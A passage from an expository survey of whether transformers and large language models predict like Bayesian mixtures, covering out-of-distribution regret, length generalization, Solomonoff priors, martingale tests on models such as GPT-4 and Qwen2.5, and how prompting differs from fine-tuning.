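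Feder and Urbanke tested their coin networks on such sequences. After 256 tosses, the network trained on two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, had a regret of 0.130 bits, and the one trained on uniformly drawn coins had a regret of 0.003 bits. The two-coin network made most of the error that its prior implies, even though it had practically no training on these contexts. Fewer than one in a trillion of its training sequences have between 40% and 60% heads at that length.

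A coin that changes partway through is even harder for this prior. Suppose the first 128 tosses come from the 0.2 coin and the rest from the 0.8 coin. Tails lead heads by about 77 when the coin changes, and the new coin reduces that lead by an average of 0.6 per toss. An exact predictor therefore needs about 128 more tosses before it assigns the two coins equal probability, and for most of that time it predicts tails with high probability. The network recovered somewhat faster, and after 228 tosses its expected regret was 0.174 bits below the exact predictor's. After 256 tosses the network's regret was slightly higher, at 0.598 bits compared with 0.569.

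The same study made similar changes to its paired source, where each token stands for two numbers that evolve independently. The code that maps pairs to tokens never changed in training. For the test, the researchers scrambled this code and kept it scrambled throughout the sequence. A predictor that uses the old code decodes each token into the wrong pair. These decoded numbers no longer evolve independently, but the predictor's prior contains only independent chains.

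The exact predictor then approaches the best description that two independent chains can give. If $(U,V)$ is the pair it reads now and $(U',V')$ the next one, its regret per token approaches

$$H(U'\mid U) + H(V'\mid V) - H(U',V'\mid U,V),$$

where $H(\cdot\mid\cdot)$ is the entropy that remains when the current values are known. The expression measures the information that two separate chains cannot use. For the more predictable of the two types of source tested, it averages 2.237 bits. The two-layer transformer's regret after 1,024 tokens was 2.309 bits, compared with 2.299 for the exact predictor. Most of the difference from 2.237 is therefore due to the limited context, which affects both predictors. A uniform forecast would have a regret of 2.89 bits, so both had lost most of their ability to predict.

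The table gives each predictor's regret on the next token after 1,024 tokens.

| Test source | Exact predictor | Two-layer transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.062 bits | 0.066 bits |
| Scrambled code | 2.299 bits | 2.309 bits |
| One chain replaced after 256 tokens | 0.236 bits | 0.239 bits |
| Both chains replaced after 256 tokens | 0.417 bits | 0.416 bits |

In the last two rows, one or both chains got new transition probabilities partway through. The exact predictor still treats all tokens as evidence about one unchanging source, so the first 256 tokens distort its forecasts even 768 tokens after the change. Because it handles the two chains separately, replacing both should add twice as much regret as replacing one. Replacing one chain added 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret, and replacing both added 0.350 bits, close to the expected 0.345.

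That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 0.345 is twice the transformer's own result for one chain. Only the factor of two comes from the Bayesian account, and any predictor that treats the chains separately and alike would show the same doubling. Comparing the regrets in the table is a stricter test, and they matched closely, though less so early in the sequence. With the scrambled code, the two-layer network's regret after 32 tokens was 0.209 bits above the exact predictor's, and the four-layer networks' was about 0.06 bits above.

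Failing to match the exact predictor can help outside the prior, as with the 0.4 coin. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports the same for transformers trained on linear regression tasks whose weight vectors pointed in a limited range of directions. Outside that range, the transformers did better than the exact Bayesian estimator, and the paper attributes this to their failure to fit it. Transformers trained on a narrow range still did badly outside it, but inside it they beat ordinary least squares when the context was short.

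### Sequences longer than any in training

Some failures outside the training distribution do not follow from the prior. Context Tree Weighting, the exact predictor for binary sources with a variable memory, works at any length and benefits from a longer context. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on 256 steps of such sources and then tested them on 1,024. All the architectures predicted fairly well up to step 256 and got worse afterwards. The LSTMs did best beyond that point, while the transformers deteriorated very quickly, whatever their size, and were often an order of magnitude worse than the other networks. The same happened on algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings, and on the outputs of random programs.

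The sources were the same as in training, so a wrong prior can't explain this. The training loss includes no forecast beyond step 256, so infinitely many predictors that differ only after that point have the same loss. The one a network learns depends on its architecture.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* suggests that the transformer's decline on sequences longer than those in training is likely caused by positional encodings, which tell it where each token is in the sequence. Grau-Moya and colleagues used sines and cosines of the position, and the combinations for later positions never appeared in training. An LSTM has no such input and applies the same update at every step, but its memory may still reach states that it never reached in training. This could explain why it also declines, but more slowly.

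Later work supports the idea that positions matter. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) studied a task in which attention must select a token by its position. The learned rule carried over exactly to longer sequences with rotary encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens, but did not extend beyond the training range with absolute encodings.

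Another remedy is to give tokens randomly sampled position values during training, so that the values in a longer context are less unfamiliar. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) tested this on small language models and seven question-answering tasks. Average accuracy on inputs longer than the training context was 35.78%, nearly the same as the standard method's 35.84% on shorter inputs. But random guessing would score about 32% on these tasks, so even a drop to chance would have lowered accuracy by only about 4 points. On three of the seven tasks, the method did not improve accuracy on long inputs.

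Even when the positions are familiar, a transformer may not recover the exact forecast. If it tracks the number of tosses through the attention on a start token, that token's share would fall from about 1/257 after 256 tosses to 1/1,025 after 1,024. The feed-forward layers would then have to compute the right probability from a share that never occurred in training.

### Widening the support with random programs

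If predictors fail on tasks outside the prior, one remedy is a prior that leaves out as little as possible. Solomonoff's prior covers every process that a computer can simulate. It uses a universal machine $U$, which can run any program, and feeds it random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The machine reads its input and writes its output in order, without erasing anything. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

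$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ that make the machine output $x$, possibly followed by more symbols, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Short programs contribute most because random bits are more likely to match them. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) describes sampling from a closely related distribution in two stages, first drawing a machine and then drawing an output from that machine. Meta-training uses the same two stages, with tasks in place of machines.

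A universal machine can imitate any other machine $T$ once it has read a description of it. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the resulting inequality:

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P_T(x),$$

where $\ell(T)$ is the length of the description. This has the same form as $\xi(x) \ge w(\tau)P_\tau(x)$, so the regret on any computable process is at most the number of bits needed to describe it. If a description of the 0.4 coin takes 100 bits, for example, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 100 bits on it in total. The two-coin prior loses more than that within about 700 tosses and never stops losing.

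Nobody can compute $M$ exactly, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever write another symbol. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. They prove that the distribution of such outputs converges to Solomonoff's prior as the limits on program length, running time and output length grow. An unlimited network trained to the optimum on these outputs would also converge to that prior. Because some programs stop writing, their experiments used a version of the prior rescaled so that the forecasts sum to one.

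Only about 0.02% of the randomly sampled programs produced output that the researchers considered interesting. Their universality theorem allows programs to be sampled from a better distribution. Program symbols can come from almost any computable probability distribution, and the resulting mixture is still a Solomonoff prior, but for a different universal machine. The distribution must give every finite beginning of a program a positive probability, and this probability must shrink to zero as the beginning gets longer. Sampling programs from a simple model of which instructions tend to follow which raised the share of interesting outputs to 2.5%, although the published results come from networks trained before this improvement.

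The theorem guarantees universality only when length and running time are unlimited. It also does not specify how many bits a given process requires under the new machine, and that number can be large.

Transfer to other data was modest. After training on program outputs, the transformers were slightly more accurate than uniform guessing, a weak baseline, on 15 algorithmic tasks they had not trained on. LSTMs transferred best to the sources with variable memory.

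Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, obtained much broader transfer by also training the source of the programs. One transformer, the generator, writes programs, and another, the learner, predicts the bytes they output. The generator is rewarded when a program's output pushes the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Rewarding programs for being hard to predict would favour random noise, which gets little reward under this scheme because it produces no consistent direction.

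Neither network trained on natural data, but the learner's loss on text, images, speech and melodies fell as a power law in the amount of computation, at rates comparable to those of networks trained directly on such data. DNA was an exception. The team did use natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, which leaks a little information about both kinds of data.

Cowsik and colleagues also trained networks on programs from a fixed universal prior in the same language, and these networks' loss on natural data improved much more slowly. A prior can therefore include nearly every process and still be poor for training, because the useful processes have so little weight that the network rarely encounters them. The adaptive generator solves this problem but complicates the Bayesian description. Its distribution changes throughout training, so the learner no longer has a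 single fixed mixture to approximate.

### When the predictor acts

A predictor with the right prior and exact inference can still fail once its own actions enter its context. Suppose a network learns to predict an expert's actions and their results, then acts in the expert's place by sampling from its predictions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that it will wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the task.

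In a simple example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so an observer who sees the expert open box 1 should conclude that the prize is there. Now suppose the trained predictor has to choose a box itself. It assigns equal probability to both and picks box 1 at random. Conditioning on that choice with Bayes' rule, as if the expert had made it, gives probability 1 of finding the prize, although the real probability is 1/2. If the frog appears, the predictor is in a context that no training sequence contains.

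The problem also arises when the expert is imperfect. Ortega and colleagues consider a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which lever is best, and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the predictor, which begins with no preference, pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The table shows its belief that lever 3 is the best, with and without counting its own choice as evidence.

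| Stage | Own choice counted | Own choice ignored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing lever 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After winning nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The predictor that counts its choice as evidence is more confident in lever 3 after pulling it and losing than it was before. Choosing a lever multiplies its odds against any other by six, and a loss divides them by only three, so its odds double with each losing pull. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, this predictor settled on a wrong lever twice. With the correction, all three runs ended mostly on the best lever.

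The correction is to leave the action out of the likelihood. For an action $a$ followed by an observation $o$, ordinary conditioning gives

$$w(\tau\mid a,o) \propto w(\tau)\,P_\tau(a)\,P_\tau(o\mid a),$$

while the corrected posterior is

$$w(\tau\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o) \propto w(\tau)\,P_\tau(o\mid a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the theory of causality, marks $a$ as an intervention. When the expert acts, the factor $P_\tau(a)$ is informative about the task because the expert's choice depends on it. The predictor chooses its action without access to the task's identity, so the action is not evidence about the task, but its result is. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) and *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) had already derived this rule. To act, the predictor draws a task from the corrected posterior and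 does what the expert would do in that task, which is called Thompson sampling.

A network can learn the corrected forecasts if its training includes its own actions. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the network forecasts the expert's action, then samples its own action, which is added to the context. The expert, who knows the task, reveals what they would have done, and the log loss scores the network's forecast of that action. Because the actions in the context come from the network, which doesn't know the task, the frequencies in the data already follow the corrected rule, and the network learns that rule by minimizing log loss.

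This method needs an expert who can respond to the network's mistakes. Recordings alone are generally not enough. If the network picks lever 3 where the recorded expert pulled lever 1, the recording doesn't show the reward lever 3 would have given. Another recording that begins with lever 3 may come from a different task, and collecting more recordings doesn't solve this. Learning from recordings requires added assumptions about what the expert knew, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered building these into meta-training an open problem.

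How much the error matters depends on what the predictor can observe. If the observations reveal the task, as when the predictor can see into the boxes, its own actions can't distort its beliefs about the task. In a conversation, a language model's words are its actions and the user's words are its observations, so the same error can arise when the user's intentions remain unclear. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Ortega extended the correction in 2026 to a Solomonoff-style mixture over all computable interactions. He proved a finite bound on the total divergence between the agent's actions and the intended ones, but nobody had yet tested the proposal experimentally.

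## Whether large language models predict like Bayesians

Researchers have no exact posterior predictive to compare with a language model's forecasts, because they don't have a program that generates web text like the one a researcher wrote to generate the training sequences in the coin experiments. They can, however, build an artificial language with a known prior and see whether a model trained on it behaves as large models do. They can also test real models for a property that a broad class of Bayesian predictors must have, whatever the prior.

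### Text as a mixture of concepts

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) took the first approach. In its model of pretraining, every document has a hidden concept, such as the conventions of a short biography. The concept fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which generates the whole document. A good predictor has to infer the concept from the text so far, so concepts play the role of tasks.

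Their example prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. The examples share a concept, but a biography usually goes on from nationality to occupation, while the prompt jumps to another person. Such jumps are improbable even under the right concept, and they could shift the posterior toward a wrong one.

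Let $\theta^*$ be the prompt's concept, $\theta$ any other, and $S_n$ the first $n$ examples. The posterior odds between the two are

$$\frac{w(\theta\mid S_n)}{w(\theta^*\mid S_n)} = \frac{w(\theta)}{w(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\ln\frac{P_\theta(S_n)}{P_{\theta^*}(S_n)}.$$

If $r_n(\theta)$ settles below zero, the odds on the wrong concept shrink exponentially. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens when

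$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) \;>\; \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}},$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens in an example and $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average evidence that token $j$ provides against $\theta$. The right-hand side limits how far the unusual starts and separators can distort the evidence in each example. If the condition holds for every wrong concept, the model's top-ranked answer converges to the best possible one as examples accumulate.

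Suppose, for illustration, that each token provides 0.5 bits of evidence and the format removes at most 3 bits per example. Examples longer than six tokens then satisfy the condition. With ten tokens, each example contributes at least 2 bits on average, so ten examples shift the odds by a factor of about a million. Some concepts may be too similar to the right one to satisfy the condition, but they also give similar answers. The paper proves that in this case the extra error falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

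The theorem assumes that the right concept is in the prior and that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. A small average error is not enough, since Reizinger and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly matches such a mixture but ranks the wrong answer first on a long prompt. The theorem also covers only which answer the model ranks first, not the probability it gives that answer.

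Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five equally likely concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs on these documents and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. Extra examples did not help when the training data contained only one concept or had random transitions, or when the prompts came from concepts outside the prior.

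Two other results are harder to fit into the theory. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer reached 81% accuracy and an LSTM 96%, although the LSTM's validation loss was slightly higher. Average loss is evidently a poor guide to performance on oddly formatted prompts. Reordering the same four examples changed a four-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. An exact predictor might show some of this effect, because the hidden state can carry over from one example to the next. The experiment scored only whether the top answer was right, so we can't tell from it how much of the effect an exact predictor would show.

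Real pretraining differs from this model in many ways. Documents change topic, and a hidden Markov model with a fixed set of states cannot capture all of their structure. Web pages also contain quizzes, tables and lists, so a prompt made of examples may be less unusual for a real model than it is in the theory. Nobody can check whether a given prompt's concept is in the prior. The work shows that Bayesian inference could produce in-context learning from ordinary documents, but not that large models work this way.

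### A test that needs no prior

Suppose a language model is given the results of some coin tosses and generates more by sampling from its own forecasts. The sampled tosses contain no new information about the coin. If the model treats the tosses as exchangeable, each sampled toss may change its forecast, but the changes must average to zero, a requirement called the *martingale property*.

Write $c$ for the context and $q$ for the model's distribution. The average forecast of $a$ after one sampled token is

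$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_b q(X_t=b\mid c)\,q(X_{t+1}=a\mid c,\,X_t=b) &= q(X_{t+1}=a\mid c)\\
&= q(X_t=a\mid c).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the law of total probability and holds for any predictor. The second swaps two tokens, which exchangeability allows. Neither line uses a prior, so the property holds for every mixture of exchangeable tasks. In the earlier two-coin example, sampling a toss after one head changes the exact forecast, but the average forecast over possible tosses stays at 0.68.

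A predictor can pass this test without learning anything, for example by always forecasting 0.5. It can also fail while being exactly Bayesian, if its model of the data is not exchangeable. Suppose a forecaster expects each coin toss to repeat the last with probability 0.8. After a head, its forecast for heads is 0.8, but after one more toss sampled from that forecast, its forecast for heads averages 0.68. The forecaster therefore fails the test, even though its forecasts are correct for a Markov chain that repeats with probability 0.8. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* stresses, exchangeability is an assumption about the data within a task, not about the network.

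### Drift in GPT, Llama and Mistral models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran the test on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The data were tosses of coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, draws from normal distributions with variance 1, and invented patient records in which fever raised the probability of a disease from 0.3 to 0.7. They told the model in the prompt that the observations were independent and identically distributed.

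For the coins and normal draws, the researchers sampled 200 continuations per setting, reshuffling the observed data before each one. They used one statistic to compare the averages of a continuation's first and second halves. They used another to check whether a sampled value was more strongly related to the next value than to later ones, which should not happen with exchangeable data. They compared both statistics with the range that an exact Bayesian predictor's continuations would produce.

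On coins, most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the observed data, with GPT-4 as the main exception. They failed more often when it was twice as long. After 100 observed tosses and 1,000 sampled ones, the open models had drifted steadily towards 1. With normal data centred on −1, every model except GPT-3.5 failed even on short continuations. GPT-3.5's samples had a variance of 0.71, but a Bayesian who knows that the noise has variance 1 can never forecast a variance below 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on the patient records, both deviated.

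Falck and colleagues also measured how much the estimated bias varied between continuations, which shows how uncertain the model is about the coin. For a Bayesian, this spread shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. It shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

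The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each token, it will do so at least once in 63% of continuations of 100 tokens. The researchers recognized this problem, so they concentrated on short continuations and discarded outliers. The failures on normally distributed data persisted despite both precautions, but each number there takes several tokens to write, which makes the task harder than predicting coin tosses.

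### How much the failures count against the Bayesian account

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* replies that the theorem predicts Bayesian forecasts only at the optimum of training, so violations show how far real models are from that optimum. This is correct, but unless someone also measures that distance, no result could count against the theory.

Even a language model that predicted its training data optimally might fail the test. On the web, a string of 0s and 1s described as coin tosses may come from a person making them up or from a puzzle with a hidden pattern. A Bayes mixture over such sources would not be exchangeable, even with a prompt stating that the tosses are independent. But when Falck and colleagues replaced the digits with random words, such as "tiger" for 1, the models behaved much the same, so learned patterns specific to strings of digits are probably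 not the cause.

Models can learn when the order of earlier trials matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models on data from psychology experiments, then shuffled the earlier trials in their contexts. Shuffling barely changed the predictions for independent judgements of similarity. It did change them, as it should, in a task where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer.

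The positional encoding is another possible cause of the failure of exchangeability, because it gives a transformer different inputs when the same examples are reordered. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on coin tosses with four kinds of encoding and with none. Without an encoding, order had no effect on the forecasts. With an encoding, the variance of the forecast across orderings was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. The researchers conclude that the encoding causes the failure, but they had designed the network without an encoding to ignore order, so its result was guaranteed.

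The researchers also changed the position numbers inside Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, so that every example appeared to start at the same place. This reduced the variance across orderings from 0.0051 to 0.0002, so positions matter in large models, but it slightly increased the loss. Qwen's original variance was thousands of times that of the small networks with position encodings, which suggests that a position encoding alone doesn't necessarily produce effects this large.

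Removing order effects would not be enough to make a model's predictions Bayesian. A forecaster who always adds 0.1 to the fraction of heads so far would forecast 0.6 after five heads in ten tosses, whatever their order. After one more toss sampled from that forecast, the next forecast would average 0.609, and forecasts would keep rising on average as more tosses were sampled.

TabPFN, a network for tabular data, may violate the martingale property even though its training data were exchangeable and its predictions do not depend on the order of the rows. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) report in *TabMGP* that it departs from both this property and a weaker condition that permits small drifts. The evidence is not firm, because elsewhere in the paper they write only that visual checks suggest subtle deviations, and the diagnostics that Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues mention were inconclusive.

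Researchers also disagree about whether such deviations matter. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) uses TabPFN only for a starting forecast and then switches to another updating rule. According to Ng and colleagues, the reason for the switch was a finding that TabPFN was not a martingale. Ng and colleagues kept TabPFN for the entire continuation, and the resulting uncertainty ranges contained the true value about as often as they should. That result makes TabPFN useful for statistics without making its updates exactly Bayesian.

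### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors and ask what the violations cost in log loss. Let $b$ be the exact forecast, $q^g$ the model's forecast when it reads the examples in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its forecasts over all orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D(b\,\|\,q^g) = D(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J, \qquad J\ge 0.$$

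The term $J$ is the extra loss from reading the examples in one arbitrary order. Suppose that after one head and one tail the exact forecast is 0.5, but the model forecasts 0.42 after HT and 0.58 after TH. The average of the two forecasts is exactly right, but each forecast alone loses about 0.019 bits. A user normally supplies only one order and so incurs this loss.

The researchers gave Qwen2.5 models strings of 0s and 1s, or of four different digits, and compared the forecasts with the KT estimator and its four-symbol version. After 256 observations in a single order, the 7-billion-parameter model's excess loss was 0.020 bits per token for two symbols and 0.039 for four. The 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.011 and 0.022. These losses are small, but on coin tosses the KT estimator loses only about 0.003 bits per toss by then from not knowing the bias.

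A context with this many observations is also a poor test of the Bayesian account, because forecasting the observed frequencies would do almost as well. Shorter contexts are more informative. The table gives the KL divergence, in bits, from the 7-billion-parameter model's order-averaged forecast to the Bayesian forecast and to the observed frequencies. The researchers mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into each to avoid infinite values.

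| Observations | Two symbols: Bayes | Two symbols: frequencies | Four symbols: Bayes | Four symbols: frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 0.116 | 0.878 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.134 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

After four observations the model is much closer to the Bayesian forecast, mainly because it assigns some probability to symbols it hasn't yet seen. Forecasts based on Laplace's rule fit nearly as well, so the comparison is little evidence of which prior the model has. On linear regression with four examples, the 7-billion-parameter model was closer to the Bayesian predictive distribution than to a point estimate with the same noise in 95% of contexts, though it was still 0.77 bits away from the Bayesian distribution.

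Chlon and colleagues also found that symbol counts causally affect Qwen's forecasts. They copied a small set of activation directions from a prompt with one count into a prompt with another. In one layer, this restored 88% of the difference in the forecast, while copying random directions restored none of it. This is better evidence than decoding alone that the model uses a sufficient statistic.

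None of this removes the drift that Falck and colleagues found. Their tests already shuffled the observed data before every continuation, so one unlucky ordering can't explain it. Chlon and colleagues measured next-token forecasts, and a bias too small to matter in one forecast can accumulate when the model generates hundreds of tokens in a row.

The size of a violation is more useful to know than whether a model passes or fails, because with enough samples a statistical test can reject any imperfect approximation, even one as close as Feder and Urbanke's coin networks. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) tested transformers trained to choose actions in bandit tasks, where the ideal model would sample from the posterior. The transformers consistently failed tests of the martingale property and of whether histories with the same sufficient statistic lead to the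 same behaviour. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only roughly fits it, and that the differences between the two are also informative.

### Newer models and the effect of post-training

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They instructed each model to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. On average, these probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The drift was smaller when the prompt began with a few answers that the model had given independently.

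The stable forecast's low accuracy casts doubt on the researchers' interpretation of it as the model's underlying belief. On one benchmark of common-sense questions, the option that Llama-3.1-8B favoured over a long run of answers was correct 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered once, as it normally would. With five independent answers in the prompt, the figure returned to 78%. The instruction to keep answering seems to have disrupted the model's answers, so some of the early drift may come from the format. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. And repeated answers to one question provide nothing to learn from, so this test is less informative than coin tosses about how a model updates on evidence.

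For models that reason at length, *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a related measure. If a model updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, nobody could predict from its initial belief which way that belief would move. The score is the slope obtained by regressing the change in belief on the initial belief. A positive slope means the model tends to become more convinced of whatever it initially believed.

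None of these martingale tests covers the frontier models of 2026. Closed models are harder to test because the prompt must not distinguish the model's own samples from the data. GPT-4's interface marked which text came from the user, so Falck and colleagues had to request one value at a time and paste each into the user's part of the prompt.

Current models have also gone through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The theorem gives no reason to expect a model to remain a Bayesian predictor of text after training on another objective. Falck and colleagues noticed that the only instruction-tuned models in their study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did worst. This suggests that tuning may make models less Bayesian, but they could not compare the same model before and after tuning, and GPT-3.5 was the only model that passed the test on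 normal data centred on −1. The Qwen models that came within a few hundredths of a bit of the KT estimator were also instruction-tuned.

The effect probably depends on what the post-training rewards. After Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences from coins whose biases were drawn uniformly, the model followed the martingale property more closely but still failed some checks. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in both of their models by training early forecasts to match later ones.

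Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, used a task in which the model recommends one of three flights and must infer the user's preferences from earlier choices. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2 9B agreed with an exact Bayesian assistant about as often as by chance. After fine-tuning on the assistant's recommendations, it agreed 84% of the time, and shuffling the evidence made no significant difference. Thus a model that approximates Bayes' rule on strings of digits can fail to apply it to a problem described in words, at least until it has trained on that problem.

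### Compressing images and sound

Another kind of evidence comes from data that a language model was never meant to predict. Any predictor can serve as a compressor, so one can measure how much a text-trained model would compress the bytes of an image. In 2023, Delétang and colleagues reported that Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43% of their original size, compared with 59% for PNG, and speech to 16%, compared with 30% for FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is far larger than the files. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* cites such results to support the view that next-token training produces general algorithmic compressors.

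Training on text does not automatically give a model this ability. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller transformers on text, images or audio, and found that the models generally transferred poorly to kinds of data they had not been trained on.

Chinchilla's results show that a model can adapt through its context to very unfamiliar data, but they are weak evidence of whether it does so by Bayes' rule. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a predictor can save many bits by expecting the next value to be close to the last few. PNG exploits the same regularity without a prior or a posterior. Log loss is the sum of the data's entropy and the predictor's excess loss, and nobody knows the entropy of photographs. A file compressed to 43% of its size could therefore be close to the Bayesian limit or far above it.

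## What the account implies for prompting and fine-tuning

People adapt a trained model either by putting something in its context or by changing its weights. For an exact Bayesian predictor, a prompt is evidence that shifts posterior probability among the tasks in the training distribution. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, which changes the distribution the network is fitted to. It can therefore change both the set of tasks and their prior probabilities.

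Suppose a predictor trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases has to forecast a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes a good prompt for this as one that sets the predictor's counters to 70 heads and 30 tails. By Laplace's rule, the forecast after this prompt is 71/102, or 0.696. The posterior on the bias has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the predictor still learns a little from later tosses, and ten more heads would raise its forecast to 0.723. Over the next 100 tosses of the 0.7 coin, its expected regret is about 0.14 bits, compared with 2.4 bits without the prompt.

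Fine-tuning the same predictor only on tosses of 0.7 coins, until it reaches the lowest possible loss, makes it forecast 0.7 before every toss. Its regret on that coin is zero, but it no longer learns from the context. On a fair coin its regret averages 0.126 bits per toss however many tosses it reads, while the prompted predictor would gradually correct its forecast. Undoing the fine-tuning also requires a saved copy of the old weights, whereas deleting the prompt is enough to restore the original predictor.

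### When a prompt is enough

Genewein and colleagues (2025) call a prompt optimal if it makes the predictor's forecasts match those of the Bayes mixture for the target tasks. They show that when the target is a single task within the support of the training prior, some prompt brings an exact Bayesian predictor as close to this match as desired, because a long enough typical sequence from that task concentrates the posterior on it.

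The 0.7 coin is outside the support of a prior that contains only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. A predictor with that prior settles on the nearer coin, as it did for the 0.4 coin. It forecasts 0.8 after the prefix of 70 heads and 30 tails, and over a long run its excess log loss approaches about 0.041 bits per toss, whatever the prefix. A uniform prior covers the 0.7 coin, so the task is not new to a predictor with that prior even if training never used that exact coin. It is hard to say which requests are new to a large language model in this sense.

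The less obvious failure concerns a target made up of several tasks. Suppose we want the predictor with the uniform prior to behave as if the next coin were either the 0.2 or the 0.8 coin, with equal probability. Both biases are in its support. But after any prefix of $n$ tosses, the variance of its posterior on the bias is at most

$$\frac{1}{4(n+3)},$$

which is 0.083 with no prefix and shrinks from there. The two-coin target has a variance of 0.09, so no prefix can produce it. Showing the predictor ten heads and ten tails only convinces it that the coin is roughly fair. Genewein and colleagues give a more general argument based on shape. The uniform prior and the likelihood of coin tosses are both log-concave, which means that their logarithms never curve upwards, and a posterior built from them has a single peak. The target has two.

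Some priors do allow a prompt to select a mixture. If the prior is an equal mixture of the two coins, they remain equally probable whenever the prompt has as many heads as tails. An unusual prompt can even widen the posterior. Suppose a coin that always lands tails has prior probability 1/1025 and a fair coin has the remaining probability. Ten tails in a row multiply the odds in favour of the always-tails coin by 1,024, making the two coins equally probable. On average, though, prompts drawn from the training distribution narrow the posterior.

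Richer training tasks can also overcome this limitation. Genewein and colleagues construct a prior over tasks made of increasingly long segments, each starting with a fresh draw from the same mixture. A prompt with many segments, some from the 0.2 coin and some from the 0.8 coin, then lets the predictor learn the mixture and use it to forecast the next segment. Solomonoff's prior includes such tasks, so a suitable prompt can bring its predictor close to any computable distribution. But the prompt may have to be very long, and it must grow with the number of tokens to be forecast. Whether short prompts would suffice is an open problem. A user can also describe a mixture to a language model in words, but the theory predicts success only if training included such descriptions followed by matching data.

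### Prefixes made of numbers

Engineers often tune a prefix by gradient descent instead of writing one. The tuned prefix is a sequence of real-valued vectors that need not correspond to tokens. In *soft prompting*, these vectors enter the network after the embedding layer, which converts each token into a vector.

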